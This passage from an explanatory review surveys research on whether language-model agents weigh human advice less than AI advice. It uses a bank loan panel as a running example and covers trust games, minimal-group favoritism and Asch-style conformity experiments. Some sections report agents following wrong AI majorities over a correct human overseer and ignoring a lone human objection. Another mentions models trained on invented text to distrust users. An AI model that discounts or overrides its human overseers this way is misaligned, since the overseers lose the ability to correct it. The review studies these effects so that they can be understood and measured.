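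The algorithm in the bets was also a prediction tool rather than an agent that reads files and argues. Bo and colleagues used the "LLM agent" wording only in the survey, where it lowered trust. The bets are therefore indirect evidence about how an agent would weigh a loan officer's advice against another agent's.

### The January 2026 rerun

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. The survey no longer showed a clear preference for humans. The average gap in trust was statistically indistinguishable from zero for five of the six models, and GPT-5's gap favored the algorithm.

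All six models also rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. The average gap could still be near zero if they rated the algorithm slightly higher on many tasks and the human higher by a wider margin on fewer tasks. The models tended to prefer human experts for subjective tasks and those that require interpretation, but overall their stated preference had shifted toward the algorithm.

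The bets became much more accurate. Bo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each round of bets. Its coefficients imply these chances that a language model picks the better predictor in a typical task.

| | When the human is better | When the algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

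For the smaller models, the disadvantage of being human fell from 47 percentage points to 5. The remaining bias is just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06).

The bias may not be gone. Among the smaller models, the odds of a correct bet were still about four times as high when the better predictor was the algorithm as when it was the human, compared with nearly eight times in 2024. The percentages are close mainly because the new models get almost every case right. A predictor that is right 90% of the time is easy to tell from one that is right 50% of the time, so there is little room for the label to affect the bet. Choosing between reviewers with records of 80% and 75% would be a harder test and more like a real loan panel.

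Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favorable writing about AI in the training data may both have contributed to the change in the survey, but they can't identify the cause. People's attitudes may have changed too. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a 2026 study of human forecasters, people gave a weight of 0.55 to advice from either a human expert or a personal AI, and 0.65 to advice from a company's AI. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

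The results of *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) suggest that what people say about trust can also differ from what they do. Participants discussed a charitable donation with a human or an LLM and rated the LLM as more trustworthy, rational and convincing. Yet they gave similar amounts whichever adviser they had, and having no adviser made no detectable difference either. The comparison is imperfect because only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a person.

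The models in the rerun are more than a year old. Chu and Huang tested seven mostly newer ones in 324 simulated collaborations, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. They calculated the best choice at every step from the stated costs and the partner's record. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62%. Sonnet also checked its partner's work in 29 of the 32 scenarios where checking cost more than it was worth. The study shows that the best recent models can use a track record well, but it doesn't test whether they use a human's record as readily as an AI's, because it doesn't compare human partners with AI partners.

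### Which people do models trust?

Models trust some people much more than others, even without an AI for comparison. Lerman and Dover ran 43,200 simulations in which five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made decisions about a person described in the prompt. The models decided how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone's nonprofit, how long to travel with a guide and how long to leave children with a babysitter. They also rated a manager. The descriptions varied in the person's competence, benevolence, integrity, age, gender and religion. A thousand people made the same kinds of decisions.

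Both the models and the people generally trusted someone more when they seemed competent and honest, but the models did so more predictably. In the loan scenario, the correlation between an applicant's perceived competence and the size of the loan was between 0.36 and 0.61 for the models and 0.18 for people. People also tended to form one overall impression, so that someone who seemed competent also seemed kind and honest, while the models kept the three qualities more separate.

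The models were also more affected by demographic details. Most recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Describing the applicant as Jewish raised the loan by $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model. These effects were strongest in decisions about money and mostly absent when the models rated a manager.

The manager scenario is closer to the loan officer's position, since the agents judge the officer as a colleague, not as a borrower. Still, a bank that puts a short biography of each reviewer in the prompt should check whether changing the name, age or gender affects the votes. Lerman and Dover studied how much the models trusted the people they were evaluating, not how much weight the models gave those people's advice, so their results can't show whether the models discount humans relative to AIs.

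### When the model can check the argument

Labels matter less when a model can judge the content itself. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logical fallacies, which are errors in an argument that a reader can spot without special knowledge. The researchers showed news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, to 505 people and three models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One comment, for example, argued that Nepalese people should keep fearing snakes because the tradition had saved many lives. Each person saw one of four authorship labels (human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance) or no label, and the models judged the comments under all five conditions.

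The labels had a large effect on people. On a five-point scale of logical soundness, they rated the fallacious comments 3.35 on average when these were labeled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written. The labels made little difference for sound comments. People who saw a human label also finished faster, which suggests that they read less critically.

In this task, the models' ratings depended little on the label, and less than the people's did. The label had a small overall effect, but no two labels differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The result also held when they asked the models to reason step by step or to act as expert evaluators.

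This need not conflict with Bajaj and Tiganj's results. When a prompt says only that nine experts answered no, the model has nothing to assess except who they are and how many agree. When a comment includes a bad argument, the model can assess the argument itself. Nahar and colleagues note that Sun and colleagues found that labels did affect models' trust ratings, and suggest that the effect depends on the task and the model. Haverals and Martin's study fits this explanation, because labels had a large effect on its literary judgments, which are hard to check.

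A label can also change a rating without changing what the model does. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, showed models a proposed answer and said that either the model itself or another assistant had written it. Labeling the answer as the model's own raised its reliability rating by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, averaged over 40 versions of various models. In a separate comparison, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. None of the labels mentioned a human, and perfect scores can hide a difference between labels, but the result suggests that a lower rating doesn't prove a model would ignore the advice.

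Giving reasons should therefore help the loan officer. If the officer points out that the applicant's debts on page 3 don't match the total on page 7, the agents can check. But they can't verify a warning based on a phone call with the applicant's largest customer, so they must decide how far to trust the officer. Labeling advice as human may therefore matter most when the advice relies on information that only a human can supply.

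### Advice from the user and from a third party

Chatbots are known for sycophancy, which means going along with the stated views of the user (the person whose request they are answering) at the expense of accuracy. This might seem to rule out discounting human advice. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that training models to be cooperative and to produce responses that people like may encourage such deference.

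The officer on the loan panel may not be the user. If the bank's software instructs the agents and then passes them five reviewers' notes, the officer is a third party whose note is one piece of evidence among several. A model could be sycophantic toward whoever instructs it and still discount a human colleague, so the officer should not be reassured by the fact that the same model always gives in when a customer argues with it.

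Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found evidence that deference to a source and deference to a user work differently inside some models. They gave eight models trivia questions and endorsed the same wrong answer in two ways. One prompt credited the answer to "the verified source". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the answer. In seven of the eight models, the verified source overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had got right on its own. It usually had a larger effect than the user did. But "verified" is a stronger word than "pretty sure", so the difference in size doesn't show that models generally trust sources more than users.

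In the more informative test, the researchers measured how the models' internal activity (long lists of numbers) changed when a source endorsed an answer and, separately, when the user did. They then removed one of these patterns of change while the model was answering. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 78 percentage points but slightly increased agreement with a wrong user. In Qwen3.5, removing the user pattern reduced agreement with the user by 42 points and with the source by only 11. The effects were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern also reduced agreement with the user by 37 points.

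Kumar and Chopra conclude that developers need to test the two kinds of deference separately. Their verified source was neither a named human nor an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how a model weighs a human colleague. It does show that we can't assume results about users apply to other people in the conversation.

### One prompt is not a conversation

Most of these experiments on models attribute advice to a made-up source by labeling it in the prompt. The experts and friends in Bajaj and Tiganj's study were invented, and the models could answer only yes or no. The models could not ask a source to explain itself or see whether its next answer was right. The studies also changed more than the word "human", since a friend differs from an LLM in other ways, and a clean test would change only the label. Some prompts also tell the model which group it belongs to. Soffer and colleagues found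 that a unanimous majority of fellow AIs swayed models slightly more than a unanimous majority with no group identity.

On a working panel, the agents would see the label "human" beside the officer's notes for months, along with a growing record of past decisions. That record could correct an initial bias, but it would be incomplete. The agents can later find out whether the borrower repaid a loan they approved over the officer's objection, but they may never learn whether the officer was right about a loan they rejected on the officer's advice.

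## Do agents share points and money less generously with humans than with AIs?

Suppose the bank gives its agents a pool of bonus points to divide among the reviewers. An agent that regards the human loan officer as an outsider might give the officer fewer points than it gives another agent. Dividing points is a simpler test than weighing advice, because there is no correct answer and the recipients' skill doesn't matter. If an agent knows only which group each recipient belongs to and keeps favoring one group, group membership is the likely reason.

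### A minimal-group experiment with 64 agents

Wang and colleagues adapted Tajfel's minimal-group experiment for 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They cast every agent as a student at the same school. In one version, they split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human, though no people took part.

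In each trial, an agent chose one of thirteen columns in a payoff table. Each column awarded points to two other students, and the agent knew only their groups. In one table, column 1 gives the first student 18 points and the second 6. Column 4 gives them 15 and 9, column 7 gives them 12 each, and column 10 gives them 9 and 15. If only the first student belongs to the agent's group, an agent that picks column 4 over column 7 gives its fellow member three more points and the outsider three fewer.

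In that table, favoritism takes as many points from the outsider as it gives the fellow member. In a second table, the outsider loses about twice as much as the fellow member gains. Column 1 gives the fellow member 12 points and the outsider −21, while column 7 gives both students zero. In a third, the outsider loses about half as much as the fellow member gains. Column 1 gives the fellow member 19 points and the outsider −14, while column 7 takes two points from each.

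The table below shows the average column the agents chose. When the two students came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so a lower number means more favoritism.

| Outsider's loss compared with the fellow member's gain | Two students from the agent's own group | One from each group, all agents | One from each group, outsiders described as human |
|---|---|---|---|
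| Double | 6.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Equal | 6.8 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Half | 6.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 |

When the outsider was another agent, favoritism was clear in all three tables and strongest where the outsider lost least from it. When the outsider was human, the agents' choices were within 0.2 columns of those they made for two members of the same group, so any remaining favoritism was tiny. Swapping the rows of the equal-cost table produced the same pattern, which rules out a simple preference for columns on the left.

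### Why did the favoritism disappear?

Wang and colleagues think that models pick up favoritism from human writing and also learn a norm of treating people fairly. The norm suppresses the favoritism only while the agent believes it is dealing with a human. They also show that the favoritism returns when an attacker manipulates this belief.

A demand effect, in which participants do what they think the experimenter wants, could produce the same results. Tajfel's experiments are famous, so a model may recognize the task and give the textbook answer. The word "human" could instead suggest a test of whether an AI treats people fairly, and the model would give the answer that passes. Both explanations predict that favoritism will return once the agent stops believing that the outsiders are human. But in ordinary work, where nothing looks like a test, a norm should still protect the loan officer,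 while a demand effect might not.

Agents may also have had a selfish motive because, according to the prompt, each agent's final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. Agents may have favored their own group because they expected its members to do the same, as some researchers suspect of Tajfel's subjects. They may also have expected humans to divide points more evenly than agents would. The experiment didn't measure these expectations.

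Another problem is that each agent's profile described a middle-school student with a name, a gender and interests. An agent playing a schoolchild may not think of humans as a different kind of being. A better test would tell the agent that it is an AI and then compare its generosity toward human and AI outsiders. Soffer and colleagues told models that they were AIs facing seven humans, but they measured agreement with wrong answers, not generosity.

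The experiment therefore shows that describing the other group as human removed the favoritism in one small model, but it doesn't show why. The norm is a plausible explanation, though the study doesn't test it against these alternatives.

### Favoritism among agents

Other studies support the first half of Wang and colleagues' account, that models favor an in-group. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, tested six fairly small open models. Each simulation had twenty agents, none described as human, divided into two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. At each of 500 turns, one agent met another chosen at random and could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer an alliance, criticize it, gossip or do nothing in particular.

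When the prompts hid the group names, the agents treated both groups alike. When the names were visible, all six models directed more friendly actions toward their own group. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, complimented fellow members about 12 percentage points more often than outsiders. The simulation also gave each pair of agents a trust score from 0 to 1, which rose after friendly actions and fell after hostile ones. By the end, trust was 0.014 to 0.100 higher within groups than between them, depending on the model. These gaps depend on Lee's scoring rules, so the difference in compliments is better evidence about the models themselves.

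An audit that counted only compliments and criticisms could easily miss this bias. When group names were visible, the overall share of each of Llama's actions changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and none of the six models criticized or gossiped more. The agents' stated reasons would not reveal much either, since the agents mentioned a group name in only 7% to 31% of turns, depending on the model. On the loan panel, an auditor would have to check who receives the follow-up questions, because the agents could be polite to everyone and still ask one another most of their questions.

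Lee's second paper on the subject, *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), reports that agents reproduce the minimal-group effect. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee's paper as evidence that arbitrary group assignments are enough to produce in-group bias.

The tendency also appears in plain text, when models have no points to share or actions to take. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". The models showed in-group solidarity and out-group hostility similar to people's. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias*, the researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on partisan text, which increased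 the bias. When they removed the sentences that praised the in-group or attacked the out-group, the in-group solidarity nearly disappeared. This fits the idea that models learn favoritism from human writing, but the study did not test AIs and humans as opposing groups.

Giving a model an identity can also make it agree less with an opposing group's values. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) had three older models answer survey questions with and without a persona that valued either individualism or collectivism. The persona reduced agreement with the opposing values about three times as much as it increased agreement with its own. The groups were human cultures and, in a second experiment, American political parties. The persona prompts also told the models to attach "extremely more importance" to one set of values, so part of the rejection may come from following instructions.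 The results are therefore weak evidence that an agent told "you are an AI assistant" will reject what humans value.

### How a small bias could spread

Caticha and colleagues simulated many biased agents that keep talking to one another. The agents are simple mathematical learners, not language models. Each has yes-or-no opinions on a set of issues and a level of trust in every other agent. When one agent states an opinion, a listener that trusts the speaker moves toward that opinion, and a listener that doesn't moves away from it. The listener's trust in the speaker also rises when they agree and falls when they disagree.

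The researchers gave each agent a meaningless label, A or B, and made some agents biased. If *h* is how strongly a listener agrees with a message, a biased listener reacts as though its agreement were *h* + *b* when the speaker shares its label and *h* − *b* when the speaker doesn't. If *b* is large enough, a biased listener can come to distrust a speaker with the other label who agrees with it.

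When no agents were biased, groups of 100 still split into two camps that distrusted each other, but the camps were unrelated to the labels. When all agents were moderately biased (*b* = 0.5), both trust and opinions divided by label. When only half were biased, but more strongly (*b* = 1), trust still divided by label even though the two labeled groups' average opinions hardly differed.

No humans took part, and a loan panel is much smaller than these populations. In separate tests, the equations correctly predicted the direction of change in a language model's opinions 95% of the time and in its trust 86% of the time. Caticha and colleagues raise the possibility that "human" and "AI" could become the two labels in a real system.

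Bias can also arise when the decision-maker belongs to neither group. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, models assigned tasks to people from invented demographic groups with no real differences. The models divided the work less fairly than human participants did, and newer and larger models were worse. Research on people suggests that this kind of bias can arise when a decision-maker stops exploring too early and judges a whole group by its first few results. The study compared only groups of people, but an agent could similarly stop sending local loans to human reviewers after one early mistake and never find out that they are good at reviewing them.

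### Trusting a partner with money

Trust games come closer to the officer's situation, because researchers can use them to compare human and AI partners directly. In the standard version, a player starts with $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner chooses how much to return. Sending money is risky, so researchers commonly treat the amount sent as a measure of trust.

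Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, ran this game with models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Most models sent more to partners described as human than to partners described as AI agents. Vicuna-33B sent $0.40 more to humans, and $0.84 less to AI agents, than to partners whose identity wasn't stated. As in the school experiment, though, the models were playing people, here with names, ages and jobs, so they might have favored humans as members of their own group.

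Most of the money GPT-4 sent seems to have been a gift rather than a sign that it trusted its partner. It sent an average of $6.90 in the ordinary game and still sent $6.30 in a version where the partner couldn't return anything. People in an earlier study sent $6.00 in the ordinary game and $3.60 when nothing could be returned. The chance of getting money back thus added $2.40 to what people sent but only $0.60 to what GPT-4 sent.

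Newer work suggests that a model's training text about people affects how it treats them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about chatbot users. One set of texts described users as mostly wanting to help others, and another described them as mostly wanting to exploit others. The copies then played trust games with partners described as a person, a chatbot user or an AI agent.

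The copies trained on exploitative users sent less money to unfamiliar people and chatbot users than the copies trained on helpful users did. The gap was smaller when the partner was an AI agent. The researchers then showed the models ten past exchanges in which the partner had returned little. The copies trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person with this record but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much came back, so the record alone can't explain the difference.

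The researchers trained these models to distrust people, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models distrust the officer. The study also compared people with a random device, not an AI agent. The gap was much smaller in copies of OLMo 3.1 trained on texts about exploitative users, which sent $1.50 to a person and $3.50 to a device with the same bad record. Qwen's stated beliefs about users shifted even when such texts made up only 1% of the training material.

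### Offers that the other player can refuse

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models with sums from $10 to $10,000. The models played for themselves in some games and advised a person in others. The table gives the share offered to a human minus the share offered to an AI, calculated from their regression results. A positive number means the human was offered more.

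| | Model plays for itself | Model advises a person |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | +20 points | +37 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8 points | −40 points |
| GPT-5 mini | +11 points | +3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +33 points | +1 point |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −22 points | +15 points |
| Mistral 7B | +15 points | +1 point |

When playing for themselves, four of the six models offered humans more than AIs. Llama 3.3 70B offered humans most of the money but other AIs nearly all of it. When it advised a person, it recommended offering more to humans than to AIs. These results show at most that some models are generous to humans under some prompts. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) proposes testing each model with several system prompts and neutral rewordings of the same task, which would help separate a stable preference from the effect of one wording.

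A model might offer a human more because it expects the human to refuse a low offer, rather than out of kindness. The models often justified generous offers as a way to avoid refusal. People typically offer 40% to 50% in this game, and players often refuse offers that seem unfair, even though refusing costs them money. A model that has learned this might expect a human to turn down a small sum that a strictly rational player would accept.

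### Generosity and judgment

A model can therefore give a person money out of kindness, because it expects a return, or to avoid a refusal. None of these motives requires it to think the person is right about anything. Even in the trust game, a generous transfer reflects at most a belief that the partner will be fair, which in Lerman and Dover's terms is a judgment about benevolence and integrity. The loan officer also needs the agents to believe in the officer's ability, which the game doesn't test.

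The amount a model sends doesn't reliably show how much it expects back. Kumar and colleagues asked about expected returns separately. When a chatbot user had a record of ten generous exchanges, both sets of Qwen copies expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10, but the copies trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and those trained on exploitative users sent $3.70. With OLMo, the copies trained on helpful users sent an unfamiliar person about three times as much as the other copies did, but expected slightly less in return.

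Generosity can also reflect poor judgment. The Qwen copies trained on helpful users still sent a person $4.30 after ten exchanges in which that person had returned little. An agent that treated the loan officer this way would be ignoring the officer's record, even if the officer benefited.

An agent might likewise give the officer an equal share of the bonus points and still dismiss the warning about the applicant's largest customer. It could use a norm of fairness toward people to divide the points, but not to judge whether the customer is leaving. Bo and colleagues' betting test is closer to the decision about whether to believe the warning. Most of the 2024 models in that test were biased against the human, even though most of the models in Xie and colleagues' trust games had sent more money to humans than to AIs.

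## Do agents side with an AI majority against a human?

On the loan panel, the officer may face four agents that all agree with one another. An agent that hasn't voted yet then sees several AIs on one side and one person on the other. That agent could side with the AIs because there are more of them, because they are AIs, or both. Psychologists separated the effects of number and identity in experiments on people, and the main experiment on language models copies their method.

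### Asch, Abrams and the effect of one ally

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one volunteer among seven to nine actors posing as volunteers. Each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but on some trials the actors, who spoke first, all named the same wrong line. According to Soffer and colleagues, the volunteers gave the actors' answer on about 32% of those trials. Psychologists call this conformity, which means giving up one's own answer for the majority's.

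Volunteers varied widely in how often they gave in to the majority. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that 30% of them were wrong on at least half of the rigged trials, and that even those who never gave in often explained, without prompting, why they disagreed. A majority of three was enough to produce the full effect.

In another version of Asch's experiment, one participant besides the volunteer gave the correct answer, and conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%. If agents reacted as people do, one correct officer would keep most undecided agents from following a mistaken majority.

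In 1990, Dominic Abrams and colleagues added group identity to the design. Their subjects went along with the majority's obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when the majority had no particular identity, 58% when its members came from the subject's own group and 8% when they came from another group.

### Seven participants with the same wrong answer

The experiment by Soffer and colleagues, in which a model sees seven participants give the same wrong answer, follows both designs. It tested twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's lines, drawn as rows of equals signs. Each model first answered every question alone. The researchers then took only the questions it got right and showed it each one again in a fresh conversation, along with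 the seven participants' answers, each just a letter that the researchers had chosen.

They divided the participants into groups by color, by model family, or into AIs and humans. For the split between AIs and humans, they told the model in the prompt that it was an AI assistant in a group study and that some participants were "AI assistants like you" and others were human. Each answer carried the label "AI assistant" or "human participant". The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer. Without labels, they did so 13.3% of the time.

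| How the groups differed | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Conformity was 4.2 points higher with an AI majority than with an unlabeled one (95% interval 1.4 to 7.0). The small drop with a human majority could be chance. Compared with the unlabeled majority, the models gave extra weight to AIs but did not reject humans, although they did reject other outsiders, even those who differed from them only in color.

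But the models followed seven AIs 5.6 points more often than seven humans who gave the same answers, with an interval of 3.4 to 7.8. This direct comparison is the one that matters for discounting. It is also cleaner than a comparison with the baseline, because its two prompts differ only in the labels beside the answers, while the baseline prompt also lacks the sentence telling the model that it is an AI too.

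Soffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did not apply the usual outsider penalty to humans. Developers train models to take human input seriously, and this may cancel the penalty. Or the models may assume that unlabeled "participants" in a study are human, in which case the baseline was already a human majority. If the second explanation is right, the same gap can be described as either extra weight for AIs or less weight for humans.

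The researchers point out a weakness in the first explanation. A model trained to agree with people should follow human majorities most closely, but these models followed AIs most closely. The researchers also note that developers publish detailed guidance on how models should treat users but say little about how much weight models should give another agent's answer in a disagreement. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether training produced the preference for AIs or merely failed to remove it.

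The gap could also arise because a model might reasonably expect an AI assistant to answer exam questions more reliably than an average person. But color is unrelated to skill, and a majority of the model's own color raised conformity by 3.1 points, nearly as much as the AI majority did. Group membership alone may therefore be enough to explain the gap. Seven AIs that agree are also weaker evidence than seven people who agree if the AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

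All these effects are small compared with those in people. Out of 100 questions that a model could solve alone, it would adopt the wrong answer on about 17 if the majority were AI and about 12 if it were human. The averages also depend heavily on Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time without labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Without Llama 3.2 3B, the AI majority's effect is slightly larger, at 4.6 points.

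### What a changed answer means

Agents sometimes change their answers without being influenced by other participants. Hao, Wu and colleagues found in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) that GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers to questions they had disagreed on, even when they received no information from one another. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that repeating a wrong answer in the prompt, without attributing it to anyone, shifted a model's answers far more than one named speaker did. Some of the 13.3% may therefore reflect repetition rather than group influence. Repetition is less likely to explain the gap between AI and human majorities, because both prompts repeated the wrong answer seven times.

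The models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment also couldn't see their own earlier answers, whereas the agents on the loan panel post an assessment before they vote. In Ni and Zou's *Silent Dissent* (2026), three scripted AI peers contradicted four open models. One of the four, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its first answer and on 89% when it couldn't. An agent that has already sided with the officer in writing may therefore be much harder to sway than Soffer and colleagues' conformity rates suggest.

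Ni and Zou also found that an agent can give in to the majority without accepting its view. In one of their examples, an agent is asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and its peers all answer Rome. An agent that repeats "Rome" may still represent Spain in its internal activity. The trace was strong in one model and weaker in others, and Ni and Zou don't call it a belief. Still, an agent could vote against the officer while its internal activity reflects facts that support the officer's view.

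### One correct human against six AIs

An oversight seat is a place in the group for a human who can check, correct or stop the agents' decision. In the closest case in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, six AIs give the same wrong answer and one human gives the right one. The researchers created this case by changing the fourth of the seven answers. The table shows how often the models still adopted the wrong answer, including when told to explain their reasoning first.

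| | No ally | One correct AI | One correct human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI majority, answer only | 17.4% | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Wrong human majority, answer only | 11.8% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| Wrong AI majority, with reasoning | 8.1% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Wrong human majority, with reasoning | 7.4% | 5.1% | 6.1% |

In the top row, a correct human made the models more likely to follow the AIs, by 2.5 points. Soffer and colleagues conclude that a human objection can backfire, and they warn that among AIs "a human voice may no longer carry the final word". Their main figure for an ally from the other group, 21.4%, is an average over all three kinds of groups, and the increase was larger for color and model family than for humans.

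The evidence that a correct human ally increases conformity is weak. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.1 to 5.0 points, and the p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold. The researchers made 21 such comparisons in answer-only mode and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If no label had any effect, about one of the 21 would still fall below the threshold by chance. But allies from the other color or model family also increased conformity, and those results are much clearer (p = 0.007 and p = 0.004). A small increase from a human ally would fit that pattern.

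The evidence is stronger that a correct human did not help when the models answered without reasoning. But a correct AI barely helped either, lowering conformity to the AI majority by half a point. Asch's ally effect was missing even when no participants were labeled. With one correct participant, average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a difference within chance. Much of the officer's difficulty would therefore come from being alone rather than from being human.

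Some of the effect may still come from the ally being human. When facing the AI majority, the models adopted the wrong answer 3.1 points more often with the human ally than with the AI ally. The AI ally helped more in all four rows of the table, though by only 0.2 points in the third. Discounting humans would produce this pattern, but Soffer and colleagues don't test the difference directly, so chance could explain some of it.

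### Why one ally helps some models

Whether an ally helps seems to depend on the model's size. In the unlabeled version, all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less with one ally, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Five of the smaller models conformed more, including Qwen2.5-7B, by 9.6 points. For models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the conformity rate rose from 10.4% with no ally to 13.5% with one. It fell below 10.4% only with three allies, when four of the seven answers were wrong. The 20.0% for a human ally is an average over all twelve models, so it may overstate the problem for larger ones.

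Hussain and Nielbo (2026) did find an ally effect in somewhat larger models. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, they tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters against AI peers. A unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of the models' correct answers on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. One correct dissenter reduced this to 15.3%. On SimpleQA, which asks for hard-to-recall facts, a correct dissenter reduced the share from 71.0% to 54.9%.

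The dissenter helped because of the answer it gave. When Hussain and Nielbo had a dissenter give a wrong answer that differed from the majority's, it made little difference on average. They also found that peers who claimed to be certain persuaded the models less than peers who only stated an answer, while peers who gave a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive.

All-AI groups can also fail to use a knowledgeable member's expertise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models did substantially worse than their best member, even when the prompt identified that member. In earlier studies, human teams matched their expert's performance once they knew who the expert was.

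### When the agent itself is wrong

In Soffer and colleagues' design, the human ally only confirms an answer the model could find alone. An overseer matters most when the agent starts out wrong, and the agent may be less likely to accept a correction than a confirmation.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the two situations in four small open models. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six invented peers and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six were wrong. Six correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of mistakes that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%. The questions the models got wrong were probably harder for them, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the officer is one person, and even six peers who agreed on the right answer got only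 about half of the mistakes corrected.

How readily a model accepts a correction also depends on what it can check. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, models that had answered wrongly switched to their peers' unanimous correct answer 59.6% of the time on MMLU and 94.3% of the time on SimpleQA. They were also most easily misled on SimpleQA, where they had little to go on except what their peers said.

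None of the peers in these two studies were labeled human, and Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities. It is therefore unknown whether agents accept a correction less readily from seven correct humans than from seven correct AIs. If they do, their preference for AIs would also make them miss good advice. The existing figures show only that this preference makes agents somewhat easier for AIs to mislead.

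### Does written reasoning remove the difference?

When Soffer and colleagues told the models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The gap between conformity to AI majorities and conformity to human majorities shrank from 5.6 points to 0.8 and was no longer statistically significant. Small effects of the color groups remained.

The backfire also disappeared when the models reasoned. A correct human lowered conformity to the AI majority from 8.1% to 6.9%, about as much as a correct AI did. Allies of both kinds reduced conformity to both human and AI majorities. These reductions are only one to two percentage points, and the p-values are again uncorrected, but they all go in the direction Asch found in people. The claim that a correct human dissenter backfires therefore applies, at most, to models that answer immediately. Soffer and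 colleagues point out that some operators limit reasoning to save money, which could bring the bias back.

Reasoning can also make an agent less open to correction. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning reduced the harm done by unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it made the models less likely to fix their own mistakes when the peers were right. The researchers suggest that a model that has written an argument for its first answer tends to keep that answer, even when the argument is bad.

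Hussain and Nielbo found an exception in subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. There, reasoning helped the model keep correct answers (up 7.2 points) and accept corrections (up 9.6 points). It helped with neither in subjects that depend on recall, so reasoning should help mainly with objections the agent can check for itself.

### Safety credentials

Soffer and colleagues also replaced the group labels with safety labels, describing some participants as "safety-audited" or "safety-aligned" and others as unaudited or unaligned. They asked the model to answer without reasoning. When the prompt gave the model no safety label of its own, it followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time if the majority had the positive label and 6.2% if it had the negative one.

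When a credentialed majority was wrong, one correct participant without the credential raised the model's conformity from 19.6% to 28.6%, while a correct participant with the credential lowered it to 16.8%. The increase with an uncredentialed ally is far larger than the increase with a human ally, and the statistical evidence for it is much stronger. Conformity with the uncredentialed ally rose further, to 35.8%, when the model was told that it had the credential too.

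The researchers conclude that credentials matter more than group membership, but this did not hold for every wording. Models told that they were unaligned followed a "safety-aligned" majority only 14.9% of the time, which was not significantly more often than they followed a majority with no labels.

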